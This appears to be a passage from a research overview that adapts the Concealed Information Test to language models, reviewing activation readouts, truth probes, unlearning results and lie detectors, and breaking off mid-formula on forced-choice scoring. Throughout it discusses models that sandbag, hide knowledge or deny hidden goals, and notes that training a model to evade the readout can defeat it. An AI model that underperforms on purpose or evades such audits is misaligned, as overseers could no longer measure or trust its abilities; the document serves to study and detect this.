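The skin conductance response to a recognized item depends little on whether the person is trying to hide that they recognize it. A witness who is eager to help responds to a stolen ring almost as strongly as a thief who is hiding what they know. Respiration and heart rate do seem to require an effort to hide something, and reaction times are most useful when the examinee has to give a false answer. The name "Concealed Information Test" is therefore slightly misleading, since skin conductance is the test's most widely studied measure.

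Researchers can make the same distinction with language models, looking either for signs that a model is concealing something, as the short-story classifier described earlier does, or for signs that it has the knowledge. A signal of knowledge is easier to develop because researchers can check it on models that answer honestly, without first building one that lies convincingly. But such a signal cannot by itself show that the model is hiding anything.

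"Knowledge" can mean at least three things. Suppose a local newspaper reported the ring theft. A language model has *familiarity* with the report if its training text included the report and this left a trace in the model. It has the *belief* that the thief took a ring if it treats this as true across different questions, for example by also rejecting the claim that he took a watch. "Belief" describes how the model uses the information and doesn't imply that the model is conscious. The model has the *ability* to find the answer if it can work it out from other information, such as lists of the shop's stock before and after the theft.

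A model can have one of these without the others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various well-known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although none of this training text stated this. So a developer may delete every document that states a fact and still end up with a model that knows it. A model may also have read a sentence once and retained nothing useful from it.

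### The probability of the true wording

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the simplest sign of recognition is a higher probability for the true wording than for the alternatives. An example is a higher probability for "the thief took a ring" than for "the thief took a watch" when the stolen item was a ring.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this idea in what is effectively a recognition test for language models. They inserted a made-up secret, such as a random number, into a model's training text, then ranked it among all possible secrets of the same form by the probability the model assigned to each. The secret's exposure is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of its rank. A nine-digit number has an exposure of about 30 if it ranks first among the billion possibilities, and 1 if it ranks halfway down, which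 is the average rank for a model not trained on it.

This works well because nobody can deduce a random number. If the model strongly prefers the right one, it must have seen that number before. Most facts are easier to guess. Jewellery thieves often take watches, so a model might find "watch" more probable than "ring" even after reading about the theft. Suppose it gives "watch" a probability of 20% and "ring" 15% when the sentence names the real shop, and 20% and 5% when it names an invented one. "Watch" is more probable in both cases, but naming the real shop tripled the probability of "ring" and left "watch" unchanged. This change is better evidence than the raw probabilities that the model has information about the theft. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar correction for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*.

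Even a corrected probability doesn't separate familiarity from ability, because a model may assign a high probability to something it has inferred rather than seen. It is also a poor way to tell whether a model has read an ordinary passage. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several methods of identifying training text from probabilities, and in most settings these barely beat guessing. Detection is hard because large models usually see each passage only once or a few times in a huge amount of text, and passages they have never seen often contain much the same wording.

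Probability has a more basic problem as a test of concealed knowledge, because training a model to deny something works by changing the probabilities of its outputs. These probabilities are therefore more like the thief's answers, the part of his behaviour he controls best, than like his sweating. They can still reveal something if the training was careless or covered only some ways of asking, but they are the first place one would expect the knowledge to disappear.

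### Features for known and unknown names

Signals inside the model may be harder to hide. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognizes a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about films, cities, songs and basketball players, and sorted the names by whether the model could give correct facts about them. They then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some features were active mostly on known names and others mostly on unknown ones, and the best ones did so in all four categories.

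The researchers also tested whether these features affect the model's answers. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model tended to decline questions about names it knew. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it was more likely to invent facts about names it didn't know. They had found the features using a version of the model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot, so chatbot training apparently made use of an existing recognition mechanism.

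Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the model a question, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which switch off the default ones. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

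This is the closest known counterpart to the orienting response. The features respond to the name itself, before the model has produced any answer. But they indicate only that the name is familiar, not that the model knows a particular fact about the person. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. They think it recognized his name well enough to switch off "I can't answer", even though it couldn't recall a paper of his.

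The limitation is serious for the ring question, because any language model is familiar with rings, watches and brooches. The features might still help test whether a model has heard of an event at all. If a model denies having heard of a censored protest, an auditor could compare its response to the protest's name with its response to similar names of invented events. Even a clear difference would not show what the model knows about the protest.

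Training a model to conceal what it knows might also remove these features. If the training changes only how the model answers and leaves recognition alone, the features should still reveal the familiar name. But the training could also teach the model to treat the name as unknown from the start, and then the signal would disappear together with the answer. The experiments on ordinary models don't show which happens.

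### Directions that track truth

An auditor testing for a particular fact needs a signal that depends on a whole statement, such as "the thief took a ring", and not only on its individual words. Several researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way of finding such a direction in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method doesn't need anyone to label the right answers. It takes a yes-or-no question and records the model's activations twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". It then trains an activation probe to turn each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the attached answer is correct. If we call these numbers *p* and *q*, training minimizes

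(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is correct. The second is small when one of the probabilities is close to 0, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every answer. On average the method was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly, as a test for concealed knowledge would need to.

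But many things besides truth satisfy these conditions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe could track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". It would output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the probe would get a perfect score without using any knowledge of the answer.

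This matters because the researchers showed that training often doesn't find the truth. When they added the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the other half, the method tended to learn which word was there. When they added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it tended to learn what Alice thought. Unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge, so a high score during training is no evidence that the probe has found that knowledge.

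Labelled examples reduce the problem because the labels show which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on one set of simple factual statements often worked on others. They could also make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting its activations along the direction they had found. This suggests that the model uses this information and doesn't merely contain it.

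Supervised probes can also learn something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on plain statements could fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that tracks it in plain statements but reverses in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements can pick up a mixture of the two.

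Negation is easy to avoid in a Concealed Information Test, because all the options for a question can have the same form. Other differences between true and false statements are harder to avoid. True statements appear more often in text, for instance, and more people agree with them. A probe trained on uncontroversial facts might therefore learn to detect whether a statement is widely made instead of whether it is true, and a fact that few people have published is true without being widely stated. Testing the probe on common misconceptions, and on obscure facts that the model demonstrably knows, would help show which property it detects.

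At best, then, a truth direction reflects what a model believes, without showing where the belief came from. Anthropic's study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and used them to arrive at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. A truth probe might well respond to "Austin" even if the model had never read a sentence linking Dallas and Austin, because the model can work out the connection while processing the prompt.

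Whether it matters that a model derived an answer rather than remembered it depends on the purpose of the test. It hardly matters if a developer wants to know whether the model could help make a weapon, because the model can supply the crucial step either way. It matters a great deal if the developer wants to know whether the model has read a confidential file. The best remedy is to ask about arbitrary details that nobody could deduce, as police examiners do when they ask which item a thief took, such as a ring rather than a watch.

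### Where the analogy fails

None of these signals is a counterpart to arousal. A person's heart slows when he tries to hide something because his brain and body are connected in ways he didn't choose. There is no comparable reason to expect concealment to have a fixed side effect in a language model, even though respiration reveals people who try to hide something. Training a model to conceal may well leave traces in its activations, but they could differ between models and training methods, so researchers would have to find them each time.

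Orienting has only a loose counterpart in language models. A thief who stole a ring responds to "ring" because the theft matters to him and because the ring is the odd one out in the list. A model's activations may distinguish the right answer even if that answer has no special importance, and if the auditor presents each option separately, there is no list in which the answer could stand out. The signal therefore depends less on the examinee's motives, and evidence about what strengthens the human response, such as the threat of punishment, doesn't carry over to models.

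A model also doesn't retain earlier questions unless the auditor leaves them in the prompt. A person's response to "ring" can fade with repetition and depend on which items came before it, so examiners have to account for both effects. An auditor can avoid them by resetting the model after every option. But running the same text again produces almost identical activations, so repetition adds almost no information.

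If we remove the random noise from the simple model in the discussion of accuracy, only the quirks of individual questions remain, with a standard deviation half the size of the recognition effect. A single question to a language model would then separate knowing from not knowing by 2 standard deviations. Asking it twelve times would not change that, but asking twelve different questions would raise the separation to about 6.9 standard deviations. The real quirks may be larger or smaller, and averaging only reduces those that vary from question to question. If the correct options are always a little more detailed than the decoys, and the probe responds to detail, asking more questions will make the auditor more confident that the model has the knowledge even when it doesn't.

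## Can recognition be read from a model's internal states?

Recognition can often be read from a model's internal states, at least for questions with a short list of possible answers. When a language model gives a wrong answer to a question it could have got right, its activations usually still distinguish the right option from the decoys. Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly and identified the right option from their activations 70% to 87% of the time. The method did at least as well on most models trained to withhold answers, but worse on one trained to imitate a weaker model. It is harder to tell from the activations whether a particular wrong answer reflects concealment or ignorance.

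### How the readout works

Dingeto shows the model a question together with its answer options, typically four, and records the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each option. By then the model has processed the whole option, whereas at the first token it may have processed only "the". In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the main model in the study, the right option could be identified from activations at the last token 85% of the time, compared with 79% for an average over all the option's tokens and 53% for the first token.

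The next step is to measure how right answers differ from decoys. This requires questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to conceal anything. For each question, Dingeto subtracts the average activations of the decoys from the activations of the right option, then averages these differences over all the questions. The result is the recognition direction, *w*:

*w* = (1/*n*) × [(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)]

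Here *n* is the number of questions, *a*₁ is the list of activations for the right option of question 1, and *b*₁ is the average of the lists for that question's decoys.

Each option of a new question then gets a score, *r*, which is the projection of its activations *x* on this direction:

*r* = *x* · *w*

The dot means we multiply each activation by the corresponding number in *w* and add up the products. Dingeto takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognizes as correct.

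This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. It has only two activations per token, whereas real models have thousands, and each question has three options.

| Question | Right option | Decoys | Average decoy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) and (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 5) | (1, 4) and (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |

The average of the two differences is *w* = (2, 1). Suppose the model has read about the ring theft but answers "a watch" when an auditor asks what the thief took. Its activations are (3, 2) for the ring, (1, 4) for the watch and (2, 1) for a brooch. The ring scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, the watch scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, and the brooch scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The ring scores highest, although the model said "a watch".

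With a real model, the researcher also has to choose which layer to use. Dingeto does this by cross-validation, fitting the direction on some questions and testing it on others. Some models also have a few activations so large that they dominate the score. Rescaling every activation to the same spread fixes this, and in Gemma 3 it raised the share of right options found from 38.9% to 73.5%.

### How often it finds the hidden answer

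The table shows the share of questions on which the readout picked the right option, with each answer position counted equally. The first row covers models told to answer wrongly, and the others cover models that researchers trained or altered to withhold answers. The last column is the unknown-item baseline, which is the same share on questions whose answers the model does not know.

| Model | Right option found | Unknown-item baseline |
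|---|---|---|
| Eight models instructed to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Trained to answer correctly only after a trigger phrase | 85% | 30% |
| Trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |

The eight models come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Other researchers had built the password-locked and circuit-broken models, so Dingeto could not have shaped them to suit the method. Circuit breaking is training that disrupts a model's activations on selected prompts, so one might have expected it to disrupt the readout too.

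A probe can score well on a lying model without detecting any knowledge. If a question has only two options and the model always lies, the right option is the one it is not about to choose. On such a task, an ordinary probe scored 98.5% by detecting the model's planned output and reversing it. Dingeto guards against this by using more than two options and by fitting the direction on honest answers before testing it on deceptive ones. Under the same kind of test, the two-option probe fell to chance accuracy, while the recognition readout still worked.

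The paper's abstract gives a range of 85% to 93% for concealment of every kind, but the figure for the model that imitates a weaker one is 63%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 74%, so the readout clearly detects something. The lower figure deserves more attention because this may be the most realistic kind of concealment in the table. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. The sandbaggers were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate an actual weaker model than when they had learned from instructions to underperform. The readout may be lower because a model can learn to reproduce a weaker model's mistakes without always working out the right answer first.

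### Does the model use this direction?

Activations can contain information that plays no part in the model's answer. To check this, Dingeto took questions that Gemma 2 9B answers correctly and changed the activations at the tokens of one wrong option:

*x* → *x* + *αw*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. If *w* marks an option as correct, the push should make the model tend to choose the wrong option. The model did so 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions of the same size, and a stronger push had a larger effect. In the same experiment, Microsoft's phi-4 chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time.

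Pushing the model towards outputting the option's letter at the same tokens had no effect, and the direction for this output was almost perpendicular to *w*. The recognition direction therefore isn't just an instruction to say "B". But pushing along *w* failed to change the model's answer about four times in five, and Dingeto could not show that the direction is necessary for correct answers. It probably contributes to the choice along with other signals.

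The signal also appears in only part of the model. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition was no better than the unknown-item baseline in the early layers, reached 85% at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the baseline near the output. This fits the account in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), in which early layers encode a signal to sandbag along a single direction and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. The right answer could therefore be available in the middle layers before the false one replaces it, and an auditor who examined only the layers nearest the output could easily miss it.

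### What happens after unlearning

Dingeto also applied the readout to models trained with one of two unlearning methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Most of the questions came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

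| Model and method | Before | After | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | 85% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RMU | 85% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | 85% | 38% | 35% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 91% | 46% | not given separately |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 91% | 51% | not given separately |

In Gemma and Qwen, recognition fell to about the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. In Zephyr it fell only partway, most clearly after NPO. The Qwen and Zephyr models came from other researchers and had also lost knowledge outside the topic they were supposed to forget.

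Another run applied unlearning only to Gemma's cybersecurity knowledge. Recognition on cybersecurity fell to 34%, below its baseline of 42%. Dingeto calls the effect domain-specific because biology and chemistry remained readable, but recognition also fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. The unlearning affected cybersecurity most, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of the other two domains or the readout's access to that knowledge.

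Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none of them can. This criterion doesn't depend on the readout, and the results mostly agree with it. They support the claim that the readout can distinguish a model that is withholding answers from one in which unlearning has worked.

These results do not show that the knowledge has left the model. RMU scrambles activations, and the readout depends on their usual arrangement. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained small decoders to generate answers directly from the activations of unlearned models. The decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from Zephyr after RMU, a combination that Dingeto also tested. Earlier researchers had found little with linear probes, which use a weighted sum of activations, as the recognition readout does.

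The decoders may have supplied some of the answers themselves. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained them on 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget and tested them on the other 20%, and related questions can share facts. Running the same decoders on a model that had never seen the material would show how much they contribute. Still, the result is a good reason to think that a fall to baseline means this readout failed to find the knowledge, and does not prove the knowledge was erased.

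The multiple-choice format can also affect the result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared several tasks built on the WMDP questions. NPO lowered performance when the model chose an answer but raised it when the model generated text. A multiple-choice test alone could therefore mislead readers about what a model can write.

### Deciding whether a wrong answer is concealment

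During an audit, nobody may know the right answer, and even if someone does, a wrong answer can come from ignorance. Dingeto therefore measures how far the model's answer falls short of the option it seems to recognize:

*D* = *r*(highest-scoring option) − *r*(option the model chose)

In the invented example, the ring scored 8 and the model chose the watch, which scored 6, so *D* is 2. If the model had answered "a ring", *D* would have been 0. In theory, *D* is large when the model hides the answer and small when it doesn't know the answer, because then no option should stand out.

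This step needs a checkpoint, an earlier version of the model saved before it learned to conceal anything. Dingeto fits the recognition direction on the checkpoint's honest answers and applies it to the suspected model. A question counts as known only if the checkpoint answers it correctly in every rotation of the answer options. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would pass on one question in 256 on average. The rule keeps out lucky guesses, but it also means the results describe what the model knows most reliably.

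The table compares the detector with two alternatives, one that uses only the wording of the options and one that uses the model's output probabilities, for example how confident it is in its answer. Each figure is the AUC for separating concealed answers from answers the model doesn't know.

| Model | Activations | Option wording | Output probabilities | Activations and outputs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
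| Trigger phrase | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not given |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

These figures are weaker than the recognition rates because detecting concealment is harder than finding the recognized answer. To find the answer, the readout only has to rank the options of one question correctly. But some option will rank first even when the model doesn't know the answer, so detecting concealment requires larger gaps on known questions than on unknown ones.

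If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier for human examinees, these AUCs can be converted into detection rates. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the questions whose answers the model doesn't know, the activation detector would catch about 20% of hidden answers in the trigger-phrase model, 54% in the password-locked model and 42% in the circuit-broken one. The corresponding figure for skin conductance in people was 46%, but that was for a whole examination, while these are for single questions. An auditor who averages over dozens of questions can learn much more about the model as a whole, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

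Activations clearly outperformed output probabilities in only one of the three models. Dingeto points out that the password-locked and circuit-broken models give their wrong answers with low confidence, which helps any detector that uses outputs. A model that concealed its knowledge better would give wrong answers with high confidence.

Dingeto instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer wrongly and sorted its answers by confidence. As confidence rose, the output-based detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation detector's stayed near 0.95. These detectors had the easier task of separating concealment from honest answers to the same questions, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, it provides the best argument for examining internal states, because activations seem to help most when the output is least informative.

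### Questions without answer options

Most questions do not come with a list of options. For these, Dingeto samples several answers from the model, treats the distinct ones as candidates, and puts each after the question in a short text. The readout then scores the last token of each candidate as before. The questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

On questions for which an honest model had produced both a right and a wrong candidate, the readout picked the correct one 71% of the time. Choosing the model's most common answer was right 56% of the time, and chance was 42% because most lists of candidates were short. The readout's advantage over the most common answer suggests that the activations contain knowledge the model doesn't reliably use.

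In a model trained to sandbag, the readout picked the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a method using only the text. Correct answers to quiz questions often fit the question better than wrong ones do, so most of that success may not come from recognition. Dingeto therefore relies on the highest score among the candidates, which tended to be higher when the model was hiding an answer than when it didn't know one (AUC 0.776). A detector based on the model's behaviour had an AUC about 0.12 lower. It is less clear here than in the multiple-choice tests which questions count as unknown, which makes the AUC harder to interpret.

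There is also a practical difficulty, because Dingeto collects some of the candidates while the model is under a prompt or trigger that makes it answer honestly. An auditor who has such a trigger can use it to get the answer and doesn't need the readout. Without one, the auditor has to get the right answer onto the list another way, perhaps from reference books or another model, because the readout can only select from the candidates it is given.

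### Evidence from other detectors

Detectors that use only a model's output have done badly in strict tests. The classifier in *Seamless Deception* checked short stories for traces of concealment. It was right more than 95% of the time about models trained to conceal, even when it was tested on new models with new secret topics. But training to conceal had made these models less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifier may mostly have detected those flaws. When models were instead prompted to conceal knowledge, accuracy was at most 73% under ideal conditions, and it fell to chance for every model with more than 70 billion parameters.

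Such detectors can also look better than they are when a test mixes several models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers that work on numerical summaries of a model's text. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging in a mixed-model test but only 2% in controlled comparisons within a single model, because they had learned to distinguish which model wrote a text instead of whether it was deceptive. Dingeto's comparison avoids this error, since the concealed and unknown answers come from the same model.

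Methods that use activations can fail too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to deny things such as believing that the user is female or habitually underperforming at maths. Three of the detectors used activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied under instruction. It was only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where guessing would score 0.5. The fourth detector, which used the models' written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

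Dingeto's readout shows no such collapse, perhaps because it measures something different. A model trained to give wrong answers might work out the right answer along the way without representing the wrong one as a lie. A recognition test would then have something to detect even though a lie detector would not. This would be an advantage of the Concealed Information Test for models, as it is for people. It remains a hypothesis until someone runs both kinds of detector on the same models, because Cooney and colleagues studied models that mostly hid facts about their own behaviour, not answers to quiz or exam questions.

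Cooney and colleagues also found little evidence that most existing model organisms hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding, which is a problem for anyone who uses them. Entering the password for a password-locked model proves that the model can give the right answer, but not that it works out the answer without the password. The 93% readout is itself the best evidence that it does.

The context in which a model answers may also matter. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, activation probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) caught only 5% of the lies told by a model trained to underperform at maths and then deny it. Their AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an example of the model underperforming appeared earlier in the conversation. These probes are meant to detect lies about a hidden goal, so the result doesn't transfer directly to recognition, but it shows how much a signal can depend on the prompt.

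In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model across many tasks. They also raised false alarms about harmless models that the opposing team had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, when they could study the models but not train them. A recognition test compares options within one question, so a habit that affects all of them equally should cancel out, much as a suspect's general fear does. This is worth testing against an opponent who is trying to cause false alarms.

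Auditors who are free to modify the model have other methods. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random noise to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to bring out hidden abilities. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, had the most success with general training against deception and with prompts that encourage honesty. None of these methods needs a list of options. A recognition test can serve as a check on them because it doesn't require the model to change its answer.

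### Does it work without a reference?

Dingeto calls the readout reference-free, meaning it needs neither a separate honest model nor a labelled collection of true statements. That is fair, but the basic method still requires some questions that the model is known to answer correctly.

Ten questions were enough to fit a direction that found the right option 82% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, and using up to 160 made no real difference. The questions can also cover a different subject from the one being tested. A direction fitted on hazardous knowledge found the right option on 81.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on 90.0% of those in a set of school science questions. A direction fitted on MMLU found the right option on 80.3% of the hazardous knowledge questions. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding what it knows about biology could therefore calibrate the readout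 on subjects where the model has no apparent reason to hide anything.

Another version of the method needs almost no labels. It finds the directions along which the options of the same question differ most, one of which resembles the recognition direction. This version scored 81.2% on MMLU and 78.8% on cybersecurity, compared with 82.5% and 85.4% for the usual method. But Dingeto used labels to choose among the candidate directions. The sign of such a direction is also arbitrary, so an auditor would need at least a little outside information to tell whether high scores mean "right" or "wrong".

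The concealment detector also needs an honest earlier checkpoint. A developer checking its own unlearning has one, as does someone comparing a possibly tampered copy of a public model with the original, but a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model does not. If a model learned to sandbag during its original training, there may be no honest version with the same abilities to calibrate the detector on.

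### What the signal means

Like the truth directions described earlier, the readout reflects what a model believes or can work out, not whether it has read a particular text. If the model has learned a common misconception, the readout should pick it out.

The unknown-item baseline also depends on correctly identifying what the model doesn't know, which nobody can observe directly. Dingeto infers ignorance from a model's failure to answer correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, so the baseline may include questions whose answers the model partly knows. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions about invented authors, whom no model can have learned about. It compares the activations for each question with those for the same question with the name removed. The differences tended to point in a common direction for Harry Potter, which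 models know well, but scattered for the invented authors. The paper's measures separated the two subjects in all ten models tested. This approach doesn't need answer options, but it indicates only whether a model knows about a subject, not which answer it recognizes.

### How much weight the results can bear

Dingeto's paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication by early October. The main experiments used fairly small open models, such as Gemma 2 9B, and Dingeto trained several of the model organisms only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. The agreement across eight models and the results on models from other researchers make it unlikely that the basic effect is due to chance. There is much less evidence for the claims about detecting concealment during an audit, and Dingeto found that training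 a model specifically to evade the readout can defeat it.

It is unclear how well the method would work on larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters that had been prompted to lie, and the detectors worked better on the more capable models. This is encouraging for internal signals in general, particularly since the traces of concealment in ordinary output became fainter as models grew. But the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie. Those models came from only two closely related base models, so the researchers could not study how size affected detection in them.

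A good next test would use models that nobody built for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* proposes Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. They often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but occasionally answer correctly. Researchers can learn what a model knows from its correct answers, without a password, and an auditor could check whether the readout detects the same facts in the activations when the model denies them.

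## Can the test be run on a model's answers alone?

A model's answers can sometimes reveal that it knows something it denies knowing. If it avoids the right answers, it may score below chance, which it can do consistently only if it has some way to tell which answers are right. But this test won't detect a model that scores near chance, and the remaining clues are weaker. Secrets can also show up in a model's writing on other subjects, although researchers have so far shown this only for secrets in the model's prompt.

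Methods like these matter because most outside auditors can send prompts to a company's model but can't record its activations.

### The forced-choice test

Psychologists developed the forced-choice test to catch people who fake memory loss or deafness. In the memory version, the examiner asks a series of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the thief took a ring or a watch. An examinee who claims not to know has to guess. Someone who really doesn't know will get about half the questions right. A thief who keeps choosing the wrong answer to look ignorant will get far fewer right, which reveals that he knows the answers.

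The forced-choice test resembles the Concealed Information Test, since both place the true detail beside decoys. But it relies on answers that the examinee chooses, whereas a polygraph records responses that he can't easily control. The forced-choice test therefore works only if he misjudges how someone without the knowledge would answer.

Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024), in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, asked 277 students to deny that they attended their own college. They started with 115 two-choice questions about the college, then dropped 24 because 20 outsiders had clearly favoured one answer and another 45 because too few students knew the right one. They classified anyone who got 16 or fewer of the remaining 46 questions right as lying, which caught 31% of the students. In seven earlier studies of mock crimes, the test had caught between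 27% and 59% of liars at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Every participant in the college study was lying, so its false-alarm rate was calculated rather than measured. Someone who picks between two answers at random has a 2.7% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 46. But if the decoys were slightly too plausible, so that people who didn't know the answers chose the truth only 40% of the time, nearly 30% of them would score that low. Decoys that stand out therefore put innocent people at risk in a forced-choice test, as critical items that stand out do in a polygraph test.

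Because the forced-choice test and skin conductance work in different ways, combining them might catch more people than either does alone. In *Combining skin conductance and forced choice in the detection of concealed information*, Meijer, Smulders and colleagues (2007) found that the combination caught more people when participants faked amnesia, but not when they had committed a mock crime. In *Psychophysiological and behavioral measures for detecting concealed information*, Nahari and Ben-Shakhar (2011) found that a combination that also included a number-guessing test helped after a mock theft. The tests became less accurate after a week, mainly for details that hadn't mattered to the theft. When the researchers tested people immediately, they couldn't distinguish thieves from innocent people who knew details of the theft.

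Ashkenazi and colleagues knew of no field studies of the forced-choice test, so all these figures describe students with little at stake.

### Why many liars escape

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 40% of people who try to beat the test mostly choose wrong answers, and the test detects these people. Another 45% to 50% realize that too many wrong answers would look suspicious, so they mix right and wrong ones to imitate guessing. Fewer than 5% answer correctly.

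A simple warning can defeat the test. In *Symptom Validity Testing for the detection of simulated amnesia*, participants pretended to have forgotten who they were. The test detected 58% of the 19 who received no advice and none of the 19 who were coached not to score below chance. Working out how the test works without being coached may help less. In *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder*, 40% of 20 students scored below chance, and those who understood the test did not seem more likely to answer at random. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

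Researchers have tried to detect people who imitate guessing by looking at the order of their answers. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a truly random sequence. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind by mixing right and wrong answers. The students were asked to pick out the green square 100 times, and the researchers compared their answers with those of simulated guessers. In the standard version of the task, the number of right answers barely distinguished the students from the simulated guessers (AUC 0.53), but the number of switches between right and wrong answers distinguished them better (AUC 0.69).

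In another version the squares varied in faintness, which makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green. The chance of a right answer depended on faintness for 28% of the students, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Some of these students did better on vivid squares and others did worse, presumably because they had different ideas of how a colour-blind person would respond.

Ashkenazi and colleagues also counted runs, or unbroken stretches of right or wrong answers. They classified students who had passed the first test as lying if they produced fewer than 18 or more than 28 runs, which raised the share they caught from 31% to 41%. This gain overstates how well the extra rule works, because the rule would also flag about 10% of honest guessers, compared with the 15% (28 of 191) it flagged among students who had passed the first test.

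### Below-chance scores in language models

Suppose an auditor asks a model 40 questions with four options each. A guesser has a one in four chance on each question, so it expects 10 right answers. The probability that it gets exactly *k* right is

*P*(*k*) = *C*(40, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

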